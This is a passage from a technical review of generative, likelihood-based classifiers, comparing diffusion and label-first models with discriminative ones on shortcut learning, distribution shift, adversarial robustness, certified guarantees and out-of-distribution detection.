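2. Mix the two into a noisy image, $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that less of the image remains.
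3. Run the network on $x_t$ once per label and collect its prediction of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y)$.
4. Record the squared error of each prediction.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, and pick the label with the lowest average error:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| \epsilon_i - \epsilon_\theta(x_{t_i}, y) \right\|^2$$

A diffusion model can't compute an exact likelihood in a single pass. But its training loss comes from an upper bound on $-\log p(x \mid y)$, so the label with the lowest error is approximately the one with the highest likelihood. The approximation weights all noise levels equally, whereas the exact bound does not, so the resulting score is only loosely a likelihood. It still classifies better than the exact bound, which lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 74.0% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

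The classifier has to test each label with the same noise patterns. Suppose one pattern gives an error of 0.140 under "blond" and 0.143 under "not blond", and the next gives 0.092 and 0.094. The errors differ by about 0.05 between patterns, but "blond" has the lower error both times, by 0.003 and 0.002. If each label were tested with different patterns, the variation between patterns would hide that small difference.

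The procedure is slow. Classifying one image with two labels and 100 noise patterns takes 200 passes through a large network. With Stable Diffusion and the 1,000 ImageNet categories, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds per image, even though they dropped unpromising labels early.

### Early results, and what else could explain them

The same paper reported the first sign of unusual robustness. It compared a diffusion model with discriminative networks, all trained only on ImageNet. The diffusion model classified 79.1% of ordinary test images correctly, against 81.2% for the best discriminative network, a vision transformer. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the diffusion model scored 30.2% and the vision transformer 20.8%. The diffusion model's effective robustness was 15 to 25 points, depending on its resolution.

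The diffusion classifier showed no such gain on two other shifted test sets. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ordinary test set, it scored 66.7% and the vision transformer 69.6%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions, it scored 33.9% and the transformer 39.9%. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet-A result may be inflated because the makers of that dataset chose photographs that ResNet-50, a discriminative network, had misclassified. Any classifier whose mistakes differ from ResNet-50's gets an advantage there, whether or not it is more robust in general.

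Discriminative image classifiers tend to take a shortcut by recognizing objects by texture, while people go by shape. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) measures this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, out of those that follow either shape or texture. People average 96%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 21%. Three text-to-image models used as classifiers scored 99% (Imagen), 93% (Stable Diffusion) and 92% (Parti).

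The models behind these numbers differ in several ways besides how they classify. The image generators were trained on large collections of captioned images, while most of the 52 standard baselines were trained on ImageNet. The generators also use language encoders, which the paper lists as a possible confound. Shape bias also depends on the prompts used. CLIP, a discriminative model that matches images with captions, had a shape bias of 57% with a set of 80 prompts and 80% with a single prompt.

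Noise is another possible cause. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a plain ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78% without any generative modelling. Noise blurs fine texture and leaves the outline, so a network that works on noisy images has to use shape. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since Parti generates images piece by piece without diffusion and still reached a shape bias of 92%. But the ResNet-50 result makes a high shape bias weak evidence that the generative objective is responsible.

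A high shape bias also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Across 17 sets of distorted images, the noisy ResNet-50 got 43% right, compared with 56% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On the same sets, Imagen scored 71%, level with CLIP, while ViT-22B, the largest discriminative model, scored 80%.

### Five benchmarks without the pretraining confound

Li and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on shortcuts, removed most of these differences by training all their classifiers from scratch on the same data. They used five benchmarks, including CelebA and Camelyon17, which appeared above. The task in Waterbirds is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the background (water or land) usually matches the bird. FMoW contains satellite images, with test images from later years and separate scores for each region. The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and many of the comments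 mention a demographic group.

They trained a diffusion model for images and a label-first language model for CivilComments. They compared these with discriminative classifiers, ResNets for images and a transformer encoder for text, using standard training and three remedies for shortcuts. One remedy trains a deliberately biased network and trains a second to focus on the examples that the first gets wrong. Another trains a network once, then repeats the high-loss examples more often in a second round. The simplest draws the same number of training examples from each class.

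Many earlier studies of these remedies chose the final model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires someone to know the spurious feature and label it. Li and colleagues allowed no such labels and chose every model by its class-balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on validation data that resembled the training data. This makes the test harder for the remedies, but closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know what shift to expect.

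The table gives accuracy in percent. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments; accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17; and worst-region accuracy in later years for FMoW.

| Benchmark | Standard training, ordinary | Standard training, shifted | Best remedy, shifted | Likelihood-based, ordinary | Likelihood-based, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
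| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The likelihood-based classifier has the best accuracy under distribution shift on all five benchmarks. The results for Waterbirds and Camelyon17 are the most convincing, because the lead is large and ordinary accuracy improves as well. FMoW shows the same pattern, but the lead over the best remedy is only four points.

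On CelebA, the diffusion classifier is 69.4% accurate on the worst group, against 50.5% for standard training. But training that draws equally from each class reaches 68.9%, with higher ordinary accuracy (94.1%) than the diffusion classifier. Class-balanced training is arguably the fairer comparison, because the diffusion classifier leaves out the prior and so also treats blond and non-blond people as equally frequent. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy is eight points higher than standard training's, but its ordinary accuracy is almost eleven points lower.

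Li and colleagues also plotted ordinary accuracy against accuracy under distribution shift for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the likelihood-based classifiers lie on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, but further up. Their accuracy under shift is higher only by as much as their higher ordinary accuracy predicts, so they have no effective robustness there. They do have effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where Li and colleagues describe the results as noisy. The likelihood-based classifiers therefore show no effective robustness on the benchmark with the largest gain in worst-group accuracy.

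Effective robustness also appeared on two further image datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30, where the test images show different subtypes of each class from the training images. The effect was much stronger on Entity-30. The discriminative results for these datasets came from earlier work, which included networks with stronger data augmentation and with adversarial training.

There is less evidence from medical images, where shortcuts such as hospital-specific markings are a familiar problem. Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025) ran an initial test of a diffusion classifier on synthetic brain scans, and Kasa and colleagues cite it alongside the five-benchmark paper as evidence that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts. Favero, Saremi and colleagues found diffusion classifiers competitive with leading discriminative ones on chest X-rays and skin lesion images (*Conditional Diffusion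 Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*). This doesn't show that diffusion classifiers avoid shortcuts, because a classifier can also do well on an ordinary test set by using the shortcuts in it.

### What produces the advantage?

According to the training-signal argument, a discriminative classifier stops learning from an example once a shortcut classifies it confidently. Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments by measuring the size of each example's gradient. Their minority group was toxic comments about Black people. In the discriminative model, the gradients from majority examples quickly fell towards zero, while those from minority examples started high and then decayed. In the label-first model, the gradients from the two groups were similar in size throughout training and rose slightly.

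This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. A model of text can always make a comment a little more probable, so its gradient would stay large even if it learned nothing more about toxicity. A label-last model's gradient persists in the same way, because it also has to predict every word. If a persistent gradient were enough to prevent shortcuts, label-last models should avoid them too.

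Li and colleagues tested exactly that. They trained the same left-to-right network on CivilComments in three ways:

| Training objective | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Label last, $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Label first, $p(x \mid y)$ | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the text made no difference when the label came last. The paper concludes that the benefit requires using the likelihood to decide, and does not come from better general features like those language models acquire in pretraining. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to a controlled experiment, since the network and the number of parameters are the same in each row. But the label-first model also has much lower ordinary accuracy than the other two, which suggests that it differs in more than its use of shortcuts.

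For images, the comparison is less controlled because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 had 26 million. Li and colleagues therefore tried larger ResNets, up to ResNet-152, with a range of learning rates and weight decay. The extra size did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW it helped only between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Even ResNet-152 is far smaller than the diffusion model, but these results give little reason to expect that more parameters would close a gap of 47 points.

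Larger likelihood-based classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments, on both ordinary and shifted data. But on Camelyon17, a small diffusion model did significantly better on data from the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size, probably because the larger one overfitted.

The image classifiers also relied partly on pretraining. Their diffusion models work on compressed images, and the network that compresses them was trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset alone, Camelyon17 accuracy at the new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. The pretrained network therefore accounts for nearly 18 points of the Waterbirds result, the best in the paper. Without it, the classifier still beats standard training by about 29 points.

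Developers seldom train a discriminative classifier from scratch. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) follows the usual protocol for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, which starts from a pretrained ResNet-50 or BERT. Training every model from scratch isolates the effect of the method, but it gives weaker evidence about whether a diffusion classifier would beat the discriminative model a developer would actually use. In one preliminary comparison by Li and colleagues, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did better on CelebA than one trained from scratch, but it did not match the effective robustness of the diffusion classifier.

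This work did not rule out an effect of noise on the image results. A diffusion model sees noisy images throughout training and classification, while the ResNets saw only flipped and cropped ones. Given how much noise changed ResNet-50's shape bias, a noise-trained ResNet on Waterbirds would be an informative baseline.

Generating images from a generative classifier can help show what it has learned. For CelebA, Li and colleagues generated images for each label at several points in training, always from the same starting noise. In the later images, the model had begun to produce blond men, so it had learned that hair colour and gender don't always go together. The early images had obvious defects even though the classifier had already reached 90% class-balanced accuracy, so good classification doesn't require good samples. The diffusion loss on validation data was a better guide to accuracy,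 which rose as that loss fell.

### Contrary evidence from text

The first doubts came from tests with damaged text. In a 2025 comparison of text classifiers on nine datasets, Kasa and colleagues deleted random tokens (words or parts of words) or replaced them with random ones. They measured how much damage it took to lower each classifier's score by 10%. At twelve layers, it took deleting 51% of the tokens in a text for the discriminative encoder, but only 38% for the label-first model. For replaced tokens, the figures were 32% and 29%. The encoder also withstood more of both kinds of damage at six layers.

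A diffusion model for text was the most robust model in three of these four tests, but this is not evidence for generative classification, because the model did not classify by the likelihood of the text. Kasa and colleagues hid the label after the words "The label is" and had the model fill it in, so the decision came from a label token, as in a label-last model.

Random damage also isn't a shortcut, because it removes information without making a spurious feature predict the wrong label. According to the paper, its findings may not extend to distribution shift. But the results do show that label-first models have no general resistance to unusual text.

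Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of experiment in *Generative vs Discriminative?* to test directly whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. They concluded that generative classifiers have no inherent tendency to do so, and that their worst-group accuracy can be much lower than that of discriminative classifiers.

**Small networks on artificial data.** Kasa, Raavi and colleagues objected to comparing logistic regression with LDA, because LDA has an exact formula that suits Gaussian data, whereas logistic regression has to find its weights step by step. They instead compared two small neural networks trained with the same optimizer and stopping rule. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters. The generative one, a type called MADE, had 18,440 and predicted each feature from the label and the preceding features. The data had the same kinds of feature as Li and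 colleagues' artificial data, and the spurious feature again agreed with the label 90% of the time.

The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary based on the core feature. MADE's boundary was curved and favoured the majority group, and its worst-group accuracy was lower at every training set size. As the number of noise features grew from 2 to 64, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only slightly. Two small transformers, one bidirectional and one left-to-right, showed the same pattern.

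**Restyled film reviews.** A language model rewrote sentences from SST-2, a set of film review sentences, in Generation Z slang or imitation Shakespeare, keeping the sentiment. The training data ranged from an even 50/50 split to a 90/10 split, in which most positive reviews were in slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. In the test data, the styles were random. The experiment compared BERT with a label-first version of GPT-2, a language model that reads from left to right.

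GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every ratio, and the gap widened as the correlation grew stronger. At 90/10, GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was close to 0% and BERT's was about 27%. The paper reports overall accuracy of about 90% for both, which must refer to data where style still correlates with sentiment. When style is random, each combination of style and sentiment makes up about a quarter of the data, so a classifier that fails completely on one combination can't exceed about 75% overall.

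The paper reasonably argues that GPT-2's collapse isn't just due to trouble reading Shakespearean English, because that would hurt positive and negative Shakespearean reviews alike, whereas the collapse occurs where style and sentiment conflict. BERT's 27% accuracy is also far below chance, so both models relied heavily on style, GPT-2 more than BERT.

Li and colleagues had found an advantage for the label-first model on **CivilComments**. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues trained models of three sizes on it from scratch and also fine-tuned pretrained ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The masked model is a BERT-style network that fills in a hidden label at the end of the text.

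| Classifier | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, label first | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Masked model, label last | 0.0 | 48.3 | 44.2 | 50.0 |

The label-first model does worse than BERT at every size, and a label-last model does best at every size except the smallest. This reverses the result of the matched test by Li and colleagues, where the label-first model did best and placing the label last made no difference. The text experiments used a single random seed, so small differences between cells mean little, but the label-first model's deficit is consistent across sizes.

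### Why do the results conflict?

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues explain their results by saying that a generative classifier has to learn everything that goes with a label, including spurious features, so it gives a low likelihood to an example without the usual spurious feature and misclassifies it. This explanation is incomplete, because a classifier compares likelihoods between labels. A blond man may be improbable among blond people, but the classifier errs only if he is more probable among non-blond people. Both kinds of classifier would agree if they had the exact probabilities, so the difference must come from errors in the models' probabilities or from how the experimenters turned scores into decisions.

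About 11% of CivilComments is toxic, which makes worst-group accuracy very sensitive to how readily a classifier flags a comment. Suppose a classifier's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for non-toxic comments and at 2 for toxic ones. Bayes' rule flags comments that score above 2.03 if we include the prior $p(y)$, but the threshold drops to 1 if we leave it out.

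| Rule, applied to the same scores | Accuracy | Toxic comments caught | Non-toxic comments passed | Class-balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the prior | 92.3% | 49% | 98% | 73% | 0.92 |
| Without the prior | 84.1% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.86 |

The classifier is the same in both rows, and so is what it has learned about toxicity. But its accuracy on toxic comments, which typically make up the worst groups, differs by 35 points between the rows.

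The pattern resembles the results of Li and colleagues, where the label-first model had lower ordinary accuracy but higher worst-group accuracy. Their label-first model leaves out the prior, whereas the discriminative and label-last models include it implicitly, so the matched test changed both the objective and the threshold. The label-first model's ordinary accuracy of 79.8% is lower than it would be if the model called every comment non-toxic, which suggests that it flagged many harmless comments. Anyone with the models could check this inference by adding the prior back in.

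The two groups also selected their models differently. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, while Kasa, Raavi and colleagues used weighted F1. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to class size, so non-toxic comments get 89% of the weight. In the example, the lower threshold scores better on class-balanced accuracy and the higher one on weighted F1. The groups used these criteria to choose between training runs and checkpoints, not thresholds, so the effect was indirect, but it would be in the direction of the observed difference. The largest label-first model in the 2026 paper has an accuracy of 90.0%, ten points higher than the label-first model in the 2025 paper, but its worst-group accuracy is 36.7%, compared with 61.4%.

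Classifiers with similar accuracy can have very different thresholds. Lowering the threshold in the example from 2.03 to 1.7 reduces accuracy by only 0.6 points but raises the share of toxic comments caught from 49% to 62%. This may be why two label-last models with almost the same accuracy, 91.7% in one paper and 91.6% in the other, have worst-group accuracies of 35.4% and 52.9%.

Under the threshold account, the label-first model of Kasa, Raavi and colleagues should have flagged too many comments, because they also assumed equal priors, but it did not. Their smallest label-first model has an accuracy of 88.6%, a weighted F1 of 0.833 and a worst-group score of exactly zero, the same as a model that always answers "non-toxic". The network saw the "non-toxic" token almost eight times as often in training, so it may have become better at predicting any text that follows it. The common label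 would then have an advantage even with equal priors.

On the artificial data, MADE probably did poorly because it fitted the densities badly. Thresholds have little to do with it, since the classes are equally common. The noise features have the same distribution under both labels, so a model that had learned that distribution would assign them the same probability under each label, and they would cancel out. MADE's accuracy was near chance with 64 noise features, so the fitted densities were wrong. MADE also hardly improved when the core feature was made more reliable, which also suggests a poor fit.

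One source of error was that MADE, as they used it, describes each feature with a single bell curve. Given the label, the spurious feature actually has two clusters of values, a large one where it agrees with the label and a small one where it does not. The same flaw makes LDA overrate the spurious feature. Even without this flaw, the analysis by Li and colleagues would favour the discriminative network here, because the data have at most 64 noise features that it could use to memorize examples, compared with 1,024.

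Developers could fairly count it against a method that it is hard to fit, whatever its theoretical merits. Matching the number of parameters doesn't make the tasks equally hard, because modelling the inputs is harder than drawing a boundary between classes. But if poor fit is the cause, a better density model should help, and the diffusion models that did well on Waterbirds and Camelyon17 are much better density models than MADE. The label-first GPT-2 also improved with size on CivilComments. The pretrained version is an exception, because it should model text best but did worse than the largest version trained from scratch.

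Kasa, Raavi and colleagues found that the gap grew with the strength of the correlation, and they chose 90% in the artificial data as a stress test. But strength alone does not explain why these classifiers succeeded in some cases and failed in others. The diffusion classifier did well on Waterbirds, where about 95% of the training birds have a matching background. On CivilComments, the two research groups disagreed even though they used the same data.

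The form of the shortcut may matter more. The restyled reviews are the strongest evidence against likelihood-based classifiers, because positive and negative reviews are about equally common in SST-2, so the prior has almost no effect. Nearly every word shows the style, while the sentiment may depend on one or two. An ideal model would count the style only once, because after a few Shakespearean words it would give more of them a high probability under either label. A real model may count it repeatedly. If each word of a 20-word review adds just 0.3 to the log-odds of the label that usually goes with its style, the total is 6, or odds of about 400 to 1, where the training data justify 9 to 1. This is a milder form of the error that naive Bayes makes with copied features.

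Diffusion may avoid the same problem on Waterbirds, even though the background also fills most of an image. At moderate noise levels the background is still visible in the noisy image, and the network can restore it about equally well under either label. The label then helps mainly with details that the noise has hidden, such as the shape of the bird. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the success on images depends more on diffusion than on likelihoods as such.

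BERT reads in both directions and GPT-2 from left to right, and their pretraining differs too, so Kasa, Raavi and colleagues present the comparison as evidence about common model families, not as proof of a cause. Results from Li and colleagues suggest how much architecture could matter. On the worst group of CivilComments, their discriminative encoder reached 53.3%, while their left-to-right network with a purely discriminative objective reached 35.7%, at nearly the same ordinary accuracy. That gap of almost 18 points is larger than BERT's lead over label-first GPT-2 at every size except the smallest. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues don't include a GPT-2 with a purely discriminative objective, which would be needed to separate the effect of reading direction from that of the objective.

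Model size is unlikely to explain the disagreement on CivilComments, because the label-first model that did well in 2025 had 42 million parameters, between the 30 million and 120 million of the ones that did badly in 2026. To settle the disagreement, researchers could train one network in all three ways, with several random seeds, and set each threshold so that every classifier passes the same share of non-toxic comments before comparing the classifiers on the toxic groups.

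## Does modelling the input help against adversarial or unfamiliar inputs?

Unlike the shifts discussed so far, adversarial inputs are chosen to fool a particular classifier. Finding them is supposedly harder when the classifier is likelihood-based. A low $p(x)$, the overall probability of the input, is also supposed to indicate that an input is unlike the training data. Nearly all the evidence on both claims comes from images, and it is weaker than the reasoning behind them. Diffusion classifiers resist small adversarial changes fairly well, but they require a very large amount of computation. Likelihood is an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar images, because they can receive higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

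### Why modelling the input might help

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For images, researchers limit the alteration in one of three ways. An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change in any single pixel value, an $L_2$ limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and an $L_0$ limit caps the number of altered pixels. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the worst change within the limit.

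*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) bases its case on the "off-manifold" conjecture. Natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, among all possible arrangements of pixels. According to the conjecture, adversarial examples lie outside it, where a discriminative classifier has no training data to determine its answers. In a likelihood-based classifier, a cat image moved slightly off the manifold should still fit "cat" much better than "dog".

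This argument becomes exact if the likelihood depends only on distance. Suppose the log-likelihood of $x$ under class $c$ is $-d_c(x)^2/2\sigma^2$, where $d_c(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that the model of class $c$ can produce. Moving $x$ by $\epsilon$ changes each distance by at most $\epsilon$, so the true class $y$ still wins as long as

$$\epsilon < \frac{d_c(x) - d_y(x)}{2} \quad \text{for every other class } c$$

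If the nearest 7 that the model can produce is at distance 2 from the input and the nearest 1 is at distance 5, no change to the input smaller than 1.5 can switch its classification from 7 to 1.

Either assumption can fail. Gilmer and colleagues challenged the conjecture in 2018 with an artificial task, telling apart points on two concentric spheres, where adversarial examples occur on the manifold itself. And many likelihood models compute the likelihood with a deep network rather than by measuring a distance, so a small change in the input can have a large effect on the result.

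### Digits and small photographs

The distance argument worked best on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit, a network that generates an image from a short code. To classify an image, they started from 8,000 random codes, searched for the code that best reproduced the image with each digit's network, and compared the resulting likelihoods.

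The classifier got 99.0% of unaltered digits right. Under an $L_2$ limit of 1.5, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 8% for an ordinary network and 35% for one trained on adversarial examples. Under an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3, however, its accuracy was only 8%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. Rounding every pixel to black or white raised the classifier's accuracy under this limit to 77%, but a discriminative network with the same rounding reached 64%, so most of that resistance came from the rounding.

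Schott and colleagues also derived a guarantee from a distance argument like the one above. On average, no $L_2$ change smaller than 0.69 could alter the decision, provided the search had found the best code. The smallest successful changes they found had a median size of 2.3, and many of the altered digits looked ambiguous to people too. But the approach did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the model's accuracy was 54% before any attack.

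Li, Bradshaw and Sharma compared four generative and three discriminative classifiers, all based on variational autoencoders. They tested them on MNIST and on only the airplane and frog images from CIFAR-10, because fully generative versions scored below 50% on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. Fooling the generative classifiers generally took larger changes to the images than fooling the discriminative ones. To classify all ten CIFAR-10 categories, they fed features from a pretrained discriminative network into the generative classifier. This combination also looked more robust than the discriminative network alone.

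*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested the version that had looked most robust. That version scored each label by adding four terms, including one for how well it reconstructed the image and one for how well the code predicted the label. Only the term for predicting the label differed much between labels, and attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

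This result refutes the claimed robustness but weakens the off-manifold argument less. If the reconstruction term hardly affected the decision, the classifier was generative in design but mostly predicted a label from a code, rather than comparing how well each class accounts for the image.

### Why weak tests make defences look strong

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. Robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst possible change to each input, so accuracy under any real attack is only an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. Most attacks use the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Random sampling, steps that are hard to differentiate and several competing loss terms can all make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples.

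The remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works. This standard is hard to meet. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. They found that designers often reuse an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

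Li, Bradshaw and Sharma checked that attacks without gradients did worse than attacks with them, which is evidence that the gradients were useful. They also designed an attack on the classifier and its detector together. Neither test singled out the label term.

Likelihood-based classifiers are especially hard to test because many sample random codes or run a search for each input. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that their design prevents an attacker from computing gradients, which may have given it an unfair advantage. To compensate, they ran many kinds of attack, including one built for their model.

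### More noise needed on ImageNet, but more confident errors

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) applied generative classifiers to ImageNet. It trained a normalizing flow, a reversible network that computes an exact likelihood, on a mixture of a likelihood loss and a label loss. The version with the most weight on likelihood classified 67.3% of images correctly, compared with 77.4% for a ResNet-50.

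Their attack succeeded against every version. It needed changes about twice as large for the most generative version as for the ResNet, but some of these changes were still hard to see. The ResNet gave the wrong label an average confidence of 67%, while the two most generative versions gave it essentially 100%. A system that defers to a person when its classifier's confidence is low would catch fewer of these errors with the generative classifier. Mackowiak and colleagues say generative classifiers seem more vulnerable in this sense.

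### Diffusion classifiers

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested the diffusion classifier on CIFAR-10. They also added a cleaning step before classification, which made five small adjustments to each image to make it more probable under the diffusion model regardless of label. The table gives accuracy in percent on 512 test images.

| Classifier | Unaltered | $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 | $L_2$ limit of 0.5 |
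|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, adversarial training for $L_\infty$ | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 |
| Discriminative, adversarial training for $L_2$ | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 |
| Earlier likelihood-based classifier (SBGC) | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 |
| Cleaning, then a discriminative network | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Cleaning, then the diffusion classifier | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

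SBGC also classifies by the likelihood of the image, so likelihood-based classification does not by itself protect against attacks. The plain diffusion classifier does much better, even without training on adversarial examples. Under the $L_\infty$ limit, though, most of the best result comes from the cleaning step, which works almost as well in front of a discriminative network as it does with the diffusion classifier, which adds four points.

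The more distinctive advantage is robustness to a wider range of changes. Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training, while the cleaned diffusion classifier does well under both limits. Chen and colleagues also tried small spatial distortions, which left the adversarially trained networks in the table with 3% to 5% accuracy. The plain diffusion classifier scored 93.55%, the same as on unaltered images. Since the attack did not lower its accuracy at all, the attack may be poorly suited to this classifier, and I would not put much weight on that figure.

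Chen and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would have 100% robust accuracy, and they attribute the real classifier's lower accuracy to imperfect density estimates. But their ideal model minimizes its loss on the test images as well as the training images. It classifies an altered image by its closeness to stored examples, which include the unaltered original. Its perfect robustness is therefore unsurprising, and is weak evidence about the robustness of a model that has never seen the original.

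The 75.7% comes from the designers' own adaptive tests, which were fairly thorough. The designers found little randomness in the gradients. They approximated the gradient for the full five-step cleaning because computing it exactly needed too much memory. With a single cleaning step, the exact and approximate gradients gave nearly the same result, 69.5% and 69.9%.

Results for a related defence, diffusion-based purification, are a reason for caution. This defence adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to a discriminative classifier. With stronger attacks, Chen and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of one such method from 71.3% to 44.5%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a figure of 16.8% from a later evaluation that controlled the randomness. The cleaning step is also a form of purification, as Chen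 and colleagues point out, although it is less random.

RobustBench, a standard ranking of robust image classifiers, doesn't accept defences that rely on randomness or optimization when classifying. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), adaptive attacks frequently break such defences, and evaluating them properly takes more care and computation. The competitive models on RobustBench use adversarial training, with diffusion models generating extra training images. Computation is another obstacle. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purification method, reports that the cleaned diffusion classifier needs several hundred times as much computation per image as that method.

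### Guarantees that hold against any attack

A certificate proves that no change below a certain size can alter the decision, which avoids the problem of weak tests. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, first proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. The limit exists because the classifier averages over random noise, and the averages for two nearby images are similar. Dividing the top label's lead by this limit gives a safe $L_2$ distance, which can never exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156.

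They obtained larger distances with randomized smoothing, which works for any classifier. One adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the top label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$, the answer is safe within an $L_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

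where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, $R$ is 0.32. At 99% to 1% it is 0.58. A classifier that is more accurate on noisy images therefore gets a stronger guarantee, and diffusion models are built to handle noisy images.

Chen and colleagues adapted the diffusion classifier to noisy inputs and certified 82.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a distance of 0.25, and 70.7% at 0.5. The best earlier method, which removes the noise with a diffusion model and then uses a discriminative classifier, reached 76.6% and 64.6%. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the new method certified 46.3% at 0.25, compared with 37.5% for the best alternative.

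This certified result is the strongest evidence that classifying by likelihood helps against attacks, because a better attack can't overturn it. But the certified changes are small. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, as the earlier $L_\infty$ tests allowed, moves it an $L_2$ distance of 1.74. At a distance of 1.0, the method certifies only 38.2% of images. The best CIFAR-10 results also take at least 100 million network passes per image.

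### Likelihood as a warning

Bayes' rule can give a confident answer for an input that fits no class. Suppose a string of nonsense has a likelihood of $10^{-12}$ as a positive film review and $10^{-14}$ as a negative one. With the earlier priors of 40% and 60%, the probability of "positive" is 98.5%, although the string resembles neither kind of review. A low $p(x)$ can show that an input is unusual, but Bayes' rule divides by $p(x)$, so the class probabilities don't reflect it. Schott and colleagues had to add a small constant to the score of every class to make their classifier unsure about unrecognizable images.

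Li, Bradshaw and Sharma instead rejected inputs whose $p(x)$ fell below a threshold. This caught heavily distorted digits but missed visibly distorted images of airplanes and frogs.

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that image models can give higher likelihoods to images from another dataset than to images like their training data. In the best-known case, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Mackowiak and colleagues note that a likelihood threshold can then be significantly worse than random guessing at detecting unfamiliar images.

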